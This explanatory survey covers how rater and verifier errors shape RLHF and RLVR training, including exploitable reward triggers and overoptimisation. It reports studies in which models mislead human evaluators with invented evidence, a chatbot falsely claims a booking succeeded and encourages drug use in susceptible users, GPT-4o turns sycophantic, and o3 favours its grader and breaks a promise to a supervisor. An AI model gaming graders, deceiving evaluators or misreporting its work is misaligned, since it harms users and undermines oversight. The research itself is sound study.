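One of their examples is a person who reviews code and sometimes misses security holes. Suppose programs 1 and 2 both work and both contain a hole, but the reviewer notices only the hole in program 1. The reviewer gives program 1 a score of −8 and program 2 a score of +2. A learner that assumes the reviewer saw everything has two contradictory scores for the same features. A learner that knows what the reviewer believed can solve two equations:

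$$\text{working} + \text{hole} = -8, \qquad \text{working} = 2$$

A security hole is therefore worth −10, so program 2 should score −8 rather than the +2 the reviewer gave it. If the reviewer had missed both holes, we could not infer their value from the feedback, and a reward function that favours security holes would fit it perfectly. The method recovers the right values from a mistaken judgement only if the reviewer recognises the same kind of fault elsewhere.

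The method also requires the designers to know which holes the reviewer missed, and if they knew that, they could tell the reviewer. It would be more useful if a model could predict what people overlook across many outputs that nobody has checked. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to do this. They show that the model of beliefs needn't be exact, as long as it can represent everything the true model can and the feedback still determines the values. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether pretrained models can meet these conditions.

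A teacher who sees everything can still be wrong about what the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) includes the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. If the cliff road saves ten minutes and going over the edge is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, the cliff road is better only when the chance of going over is below 0.1%. A rater who watches a clip of flawless driving along the cliff may prefer that road, and training will then teach a less skilful car to take it.

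Dandekar and colleagues simulated this on a grid with two cliff squares. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who assumed it had perfect control produced a policy with an average return of −8.5, compared with −7.4 for raters who knew about the random moves. But when only 10% of moves were random, the raters who wrongly assumed perfect control produced the better policy, with an average return of 3.1 against 1.5.

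Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences. Participants compared pairs of driving videos, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, some watched the car drive well and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen it crash preferred cautious driving more often. The effect was small (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group), neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video beforehand, and the analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. Still, the result suggests that people may choose the slower video either because they value caution or because they doubt the car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, which may be easier than inferring their doubts from their votes.

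Other raters lack the knowledge to judge an answer. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well a rater's choice is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models from existing methods.

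A simple version of this idea gives raters a lower β on subjects they know little about. That works if ignorance makes them guess. But suppose people without medical training prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one 70% of the time. With β = 1, the formula implies the wrong answer is better by 0.8. With β = 0.1, it implies the wrong answer is better by 8.5, because only a very large difference could sway such insensitive raters that often. Lowering β therefore makes the inferred values worse, unless better-informed raters judge similar answers. The model would have to include the raters' taste for fluency, and measuring that taste requires someone who knows which answers are correct.

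## What wrong rewards do in reinforcement learning

In arithmetic and programming, researchers usually know which answers are correct, so they can build an artificial teacher that makes only the mistakes they choose, train a policy on its verdicts, and measure the policy's true performance.

Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a verifier. The verifier compares the policy's final answer with an answer key, or runs its program on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same question, and each reward counts relative to the others:

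$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

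A verifier errs when it accepts a bad output (a *false positive*) or rejects a good one (a *false negative*). To plant errors, researchers have a correct verifier judge each output, then change some of the verdicts before the policy receives them. Because the policy produces the outputs that the verifier judges, training can change how often the verifier errs.

### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

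Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what noisy verdicts do to GRPO. A good output earns a reward with probability TPR (the true positive rate), and a bad one with probability FPR (the false positive rate). Their average rewards therefore differ by

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality has J = 0. If the verifier flips both kinds of verdict at the same rate p, J equals 1 − 2p, which is also the signal that remains in randomly flipped labels.

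GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so the average advantage of good outputs is J/σ higher than that of bad ones. Let b be the share of the policy's outputs for a given question that are bad. In the simplest version of the theory, b changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, b^2(1-b)^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where η is the learning rate and q is the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. Only J can change the sign of this expression. If J is positive, bad outputs die out. If J is zero, b merely drifts, and if J is negative, bad outputs take over. Learning is slow when nearly all outputs are good or nearly all are bad, because GRPO learns from the contrast between them.

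For example, take a verifier that accepts 75% of good outputs and 25% of bad ones, so that J = 0.5. When half of the outputs are bad, it accepts half of all outputs, σ is 0.5, and b falls at a rate of 0.0625η, compared with 0.125η for a perfect verifier. Training with the noisy verifier therefore takes about twice as long at this stage, which is also Rad and colleagues' rough estimate for training as a whole. The same equation gives a much larger slowdown in the last stage. Once only 1% of outputs are bad, their share falls about nine times more slowly with the noisy verifier than with the perfect one.

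Rad and colleagues summarise the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that when J is positive, noise delays the outcome but doesn't change it. This has two limits. First, a policy that never produces a good output has nothing to reinforce, so it stays where it is. Second, if training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards its starting point, b settles above zero at a level that depends on J, so noise makes the final policy worse as well as slower to train.

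The theory also assumes that errors are random, and the experiments enforced this by flipping verdicts independently. Rad and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems, using several combinations of error rates and no KL penalty:

| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | New problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
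| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to program. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, when all the noisy runs were still behind, so it doesn't confirm that noisy training eventually catches up.

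The equation may explain why the two runs with J = 0.3 ended differently. At the start, about 87% of the programs were bad. The verifier with only false negatives accepted about 4% of all programs, and the one with only false positives accepted about 74%. Their values of σ were therefore about 0.19 and 0.44, which makes learning more than twice as fast with the first verifier. The equation predicts the reverse once most outputs are good, so false positives slow learning more than false negatives do mainly on problems that the policy usually gets wrong.

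### Gains from random rewards

A verifier that ignores the answer has J = 0, so a model should learn nothing from its rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparent counterexample. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 points from rewarding any answer in the right format.

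Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gains must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues found one candidate, the model's tendency to reason in computer code without running it. With spurious rewards, the share of answers written this way rose from 65% to over 90%. They attribute the rise to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much the probability of each word can change in one update. If the limit is a 20% increase, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a word at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write, even when the rewards are random. Other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from the same rewards.

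Later papers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after reading the first 60% of each, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. On problems the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise concludes, from changes inside the network, that spurious rewards activate memorised answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found gains in other model families too, and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

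Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, made a more moderate claim about robustness. They reversed every reward on a random 40% of the questions, so that the policy was rewarded for wrong answers and not for right ones. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from about 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards on half of the questions, as the theory predicts for J = 0.

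In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 stock phrases, such as "first, I need to". The score peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. Most of the improvement from 5% to over 70% therefore didn't require checking the answers. By this comparison, correct rewards added only about 6 points, and reversing 40% of them removed 4 of those points.

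### Wrong labels that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the "incorrect" labels in the study by Shao's team. These labels were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers to mathematics problems that had been marked wrong. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of them and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

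They then used a stronger language model to list every valid answer to each problem, removed all the labels that matched one, and checked samples by hand. This eliminated 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems whose labels were truly wrong. A model trained on these wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over the tests, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

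Even the model trained only on wrong labels had higher first-attempt accuracy after training than before. This is surprising because a verifier with only wrong answers in its key rejects every right answer and accepts some wrong ones, which makes J negative. A likely reason is that the wrong labels followed no simple rule. To earn a reward, the model had to reach one particular wrong number on each problem, which taught it little about how to get new problems wrong. It could still learn to present its answers properly. In the Python experiment, by contrast, the verifier favoured broken programs of any kind, and writing broken programs is easy to learn.

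Training on the wrong labels narrowed what the model could do, since it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each. The labels were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it often matched them without learning anything new, and the rewards reinforced errors it already made. Its average reward was more than twice that of the model trained on correct labels.

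Random labels did the most harm. Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random whole number as its official answer, and the model ended up 7 to 28 points below its starting score. This doesn't refute the finding about random rewards, because a coin toss rewards half of all outputs, while a random official answer leaves almost every output without a reward.

In a further test, Zhu and Kang used real human errors from BIRD, a dataset of questions in ordinary English, each paired with a database query that people wrote to answer it. One researcher proposed corrections to 600 of these pairs and a second checked them. They found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected pairs. Training on the originals gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected pairs.

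This experiment is the most direct evidence here about human errors, because nobody introduced them on purpose. It also suggests that large models don't correct for human mistakes on their own. But the models trained for ten passes on only 600 questions, so the errors had little chance to average out. The experiment doesn't show how much of the lost performance more data would have recovered.

### Errors a policy can exploit

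None of these tests gave the policy an easy way to cause an error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, did so deliberately. Their task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with verifiers that made either random or systematic errors. Afterwards, they tested the models on 500 new sums:

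| Planted error | Qwen, % correct | OLMo, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
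| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a certain format, the models stopped using it and went on learning. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay.

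Systematic false positives did much more harm. With the "Certainly" trigger, the models learned to start with that word and then do the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly every output contained the trigger, nearly every output earned the full reward, so the false positive rate was close to 1, J was close to zero and learning stopped. Egashira and colleagues call this a *plateau*.

Performance collapsed with the "python" trigger. Instead of just adding the word to a normal answer, the models wrote a short Python program and made up its output, since they couldn't run it. One model made up an output of about −33.05 for the sum above, which comes to 79.637. The verifier accepted it, and the models stopped working out the sums.

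Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether an exploitable error leads to a plateau or a collapse depends on the behaviour that comes with the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. It is positive if those outputs tend to be better than the rest.

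They tested this on 51 three-word phrases, training a separate model for each with a verifier that accepted any output containing the phrase. "To the result", as in "add 740.756 to the result", appeared in 12% of outputs before training and had a positive conditional advantage. The model trained on it levelled off at 68% correct. "Reason step by" was about as common but had a negative conditional advantage, because it comes from the instructions and not from a solution. The model trained on it came to repeat the instructions and got 2% correct. "Let me verify" was rarer, at 6%, and also tended to appear in worse answers. The model trained on it stopped using the phrase and reached 89% correct.

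A verifier's average error rate before training is a poor guide to how well the trained policy will perform. In one comparison, one verifier accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low, while another accepted answers that erred in only one of those directions. The second verifier made fewer errors at the start but trained worse policies, probably because it consistently pushed them in that direction.

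Some triggers had no effect because the policy never produced them. For example, a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it never received the reward for that word. In the only test of whether size protects a model, one with 32 billion parameters plateaued and collapsed on the same triggers as the smaller models.

The "python" error was also much less harmful when it was unreliable. If the verifier accepted wrong outputs containing the trigger 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer ended in complete collapse. Qwen's score began to fall, then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the trigger, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier. A right answer always earned the full reward, so at this rate, a policy that got more than half of its sums right earned more reward by doing the arithmetic than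 by relying on the trigger.

Using a correct verifier on some steps also helped. One step in ten was enough to make most plateaus temporary, so that learning was only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse took one step in two. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Reconciling the results

The studies that found robustness and those that found damage mostly tested different kinds of error. Lv's team reversed rewards at random. Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, and Egashira and colleagues used errors that the policy could reliably trigger. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of error determines whether learning slows, stalls or collapses, while the error rate mainly determines how much accuracy is lost within each of these patterns.

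Errors in real verifiers fit this account. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which the judge, a language model, tended to approve any response that opened like a piece of reasoning. After the policy was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. By contrast, programming tests that wrongly passed some bad programs raised the rewards during training without lowering accuracy on new problems. The policy apparently never learned to write bad programs that would pass.

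Different types of verifier tend to make different errors. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unusual form, while language models that act as judges lean towards accepting answers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The language model still has a J of about 0.5, so if its errors were random, they would only slow training. However, a policy may learn to exploit whatever causes them.

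Random errors can also do harm. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, although J = 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. It had also learned much less than the Qwen models from correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose work is also in the survey, found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time and with a KL penalty, both of which reduce a model's chance of catching up with one trained on correct rewards.

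The harm also depends on whether the flips are scattered across individual answers or cover every answer to a question. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual rewards, the policy lost 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than it lost when they reversed up to 15% of whole groups. This may be because a scattered flip gives two equally good answers to the same question different rewards, and GRPO learns from those differences. Lv and colleagues had expected scattered flips to have little effect on the final result, so they reversed all the rewards on a question together.

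The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The dispute over random rewards shows why this is risky, since some Qwen models may have memorised the test problems.

### What carries over to human teachers

The difference between errors that a policy can trigger and errors that it can't should apply to people too, because it doesn't depend on who makes the errors. If independent slips caused all of the InstructGPT labellers' disagreements, their error rate would be about 16%, which gives a J of 0.68. By the theory of Rad and colleagues, slips at that rate would slow training but not reverse it. With the usual KL penalty, they would also make the final policy somewhat worse.

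Lv and colleagues trained reward models on human ratings of helpfulness and saved them at different stages, when they agreed with the raters on 85%, 75% and 65% of responses. They used each saved model to train a policy, and a language model compared the policies' answers. The win rate of the policy trained with the 85% model exceeded its loss rate by only 4 percentage points against the 75% policy, but by 25 points against the 65% policy. Moderate inaccuracy in a reward model therefore did little harm. But accuracy here means agreement with the raters, so the experiment can't show the effect of biases the raters share.

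Human biases may resemble either trigger. Raters' preference for confident openings is like the "Certainly" trigger, because a policy can satisfy it and still answer correctly. Raters' habit of approving code that looks right without running it is closer to the "python" trigger, because it rewards code for looking right whether or not it works. A policy that learns to exploit this habit could get worse while its ratings improve.

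Real people are less predictable than a verifier that always accepts a keyword, but that may not stop a policy from learning to trick them. In the half-rewarded trigger experiment, the models could learn to get most of the sums right, so correct answers soon earned more reward than the trigger. On a task that the policy can't master, a trick that fools raters half of the time could remain its best option.

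The second reason is that RLHF usually scores outputs with a reward model. A binary verifier gives a right answer the full reward with or without the trigger, so a policy that has learned the task gains no reward by adding it. A reward model can still score one right answer above another. If raters favour confident answers even slightly, a right answer can score higher when it sounds confident, so the policy can gain reward by sounding confident every time.

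Raters' errors may also change during training, so measuring them once at the start may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a language model judged answers without an answer key. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. If people are similar, raters who reliably catch an early model's mistakes may miss most of a later model's.

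## When training optimises against human judgement

Training changes the outputs that raters judge, so raters can become less accurate even if they judge in the same way throughout. The same is true of a reward model. Developers usually test one on outputs they collected beforehand, so its errors don't affect which outputs are in the test. During training, though, the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, some because they are good and others because it overrates them.

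### The best of a hundred

Suppose an output's score is its true value V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error of a randomly chosen output is zero on average. But if a system generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 3.5 on average. Because V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of this on average, so the selected output's true value averages only about 1.8.

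| Outputs generated | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | Average true value of the best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Choosing by an imperfect score still works here. The winner keeps getting better as the search widens, but it is never as good as it looks, and the shortfall grows from 1.1 points to 2.7. With normal distributions, the share of the winning score that is real is

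$$\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, one fifth of a score's distance from the average is expected to reflect true value. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs is then expected to score 5.6 standard deviations of the true values above average, but to be worth only 1.1 above average.

The reward model makes the errors in this example. As raters make more comparisons, their random mistakes contribute less to these errors, but any bias they share remains.

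### When the gain disappears

The example depends on large errors being extremely rare. With normal distributions, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to combine a true value of 5 with an error of 5 as to come from an error of 10 alone. If the errors are instead *heavy-tailed*, very large ones are, roughly speaking, not so rare. If an error of 10 is one-eighth as likely as an error of 5, for example, a score of 10 is about 30,000 times as likely to come from error alone as from an even split. Searching for higher scores then mostly finds larger errors.

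A KL penalty doesn't rule out large gains in reward with almost no change in quality. Suppose the starting model produces an output that scores 1,000 or more once in a million times. A new policy that does so 1% of the time, and otherwise writes as before, gains about 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08. If scores of 100,000 or more occur once in ten billion times, a policy that produces one in every 10,000 outputs gains just as much with a divergence of about 0.001. With the weight of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, the penalty is less than a hundredth of a point in both cases. Nearly all the policy's outputs are the same as before, so their average quality has hardly changed.

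Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy like this, with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily low KL divergence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a policy. A policy learns only from outputs it produces, so it would have to produce the one-in-ten-billion output by chance or reach it by smaller steps.

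They also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the models would overrate. The highest-scoring string got 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for a chatbot's ordinary outputs, but the chatbot would almost never write it. Using it 1% of the time would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

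Extreme errors therefore don't seem to have been a problem in these models. The independence assumption is more doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. For example, inventing a statistic makes an answer worse but may also raise its score. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A reward model can have a tiny average error because the outputs it overrates are rare in the test data, but a policy trained against it may learn to produce little else. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which the resulting policy can still be bad. They also proved that a low enough error guarantees a good policy, but how low depends on the data.

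### The robot hand and the summaries

The best-known early case is from 2017, when OpenAI researchers used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched video from a single camera, which made depth hard to judge. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and the raters approved. Some of its early movements happened to look like grasping, and the comparisons reinforced them, so it didn't need any concept of a rater or a camera to learn this. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

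Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, using weaker and weaker KL penalties, then asked people to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more. People's ratings rose at first but then fell, until the reward model was giving high scores to summaries that people disliked. The raters were right, as the most heavily optimised summaries contained strings of question marks and the phrase "pls halp". This pattern, in which a score keeps rising while true quality falls, is called *overoptimisation*.

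In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it more precisely. They treated one large reward model as the ground truth, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. When they generated n outputs and kept the highest-scoring one, the gain in true score closely followed

$$\text{gain} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the starting model}}$$

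where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more data allowed higher true scores. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

People could see that the "pls halp" summaries were bad, so new ratings exposed the problem. New ratings of the robot hand from the same camera angle would have repeated the mistake. Optimisation can thus exploit the difference between the reward model and the raters, or the difference between the raters and the truth. The second is harder to detect, and for years the evidence for it in language models was mostly indirect.

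### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and two tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

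The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter reading model once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with another that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from different models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They chose simple tests because people in a pilot study had usually relied on a few of them.

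| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. After the models were trained with the first reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They hadn't become careless, since they used all three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

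Before RLHF, the reading model also invented evidence, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model sometimes argued for one answer and then switched to the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with convincing statistics or selected quotations. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read. They often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, while a program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58% but was easier to recognise as faulty.

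Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits affect how widely the result applies. Few people can read 5,000 tokens (about 3,700 words) in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People with more time would probably do better. On the other hand, the models were small by current standards, and nobody had trained them to deceive. The researchers also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the new programs.

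### Feedback from users

Users judge a model's replies to their own messages, which contain clues about what will please them, whereas paid raters usually judge replies to other people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model can learn from these clues. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

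In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence gave good ratings for encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Both behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

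The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to encouragement to use drugs. Each conversation included some background on the user, and the chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice. If it had been unable to tell users apart, training would have eliminated the encouragement, because it would have annoyed the other 98%. A small overall error rate offers little protection when the model can recognise the people who make the errors. Unlike verifier errors that a policy triggers with a word such as "python", these errors have a trigger that is already in the user's message, so the policy only has to detect it.

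Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Removing training conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The experiment used simulated users, which limits what it can show about real ones. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected bad behaviour to be rewarded, and a language model may simulate gullible people too simply. For their result to apply to real users, only a few of them need to reward harmful replies in a recognisable way. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how common such users are.

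ChatGPT provided a less controlled example in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, on 25 April, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In May, the company wrote that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that, together, these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

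OpenAI's automatic tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. None of the tests that could stop a launch measured flattery. The explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, but the explanation fits the earlier finding that people tend to prefer replies that match their beliefs.

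### Models that follow the grader

A policy can exploit raters without having an internal model of them, as the robot hand did. A more capable model might learn to infer what its grader wants and do that, which would let it exploit errors that never came up in training. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one whose goal is to do the task well, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour.

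Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models put graders ahead of users by changing what the models believed each group prefers. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, to teach it that graders reward one style of code while users prefer another. They taught a second copy the reverse. If both copies write in the style they believe graders like, they are putting graders ahead of users. Changing only the belief about graders would have given ambiguous results, because a model might conclude that users like whatever graders like.

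The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between users and the leadership, the results changed much less over the run.

They then tried a conflict with higher stakes. In a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it couldn't finish the task without the tool. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

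| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only this case would have thought that training had improved the model.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a user, a grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each one served. The o3 results come from unreleased versions, so they don't show how the finished product behaves. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate them on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. OpenAI's run may have involved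 much more reinforcement learning, or the effect may depend on the tasks, but one replication isn't enough to determine which.

In theory, training on a wider range of tasks should favour reasoning about what the grader will reward. A trick that works on only one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, while reasoning about the grader may raise reward on all of them, even if training includes 1,000 kinds. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reasoning about reward becomes dominant by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. Developers can't simply avoid varied training, because they need it to make useful skills general.

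Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors, makes such arguments testable. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers tested the framework on different training pipelines and models.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

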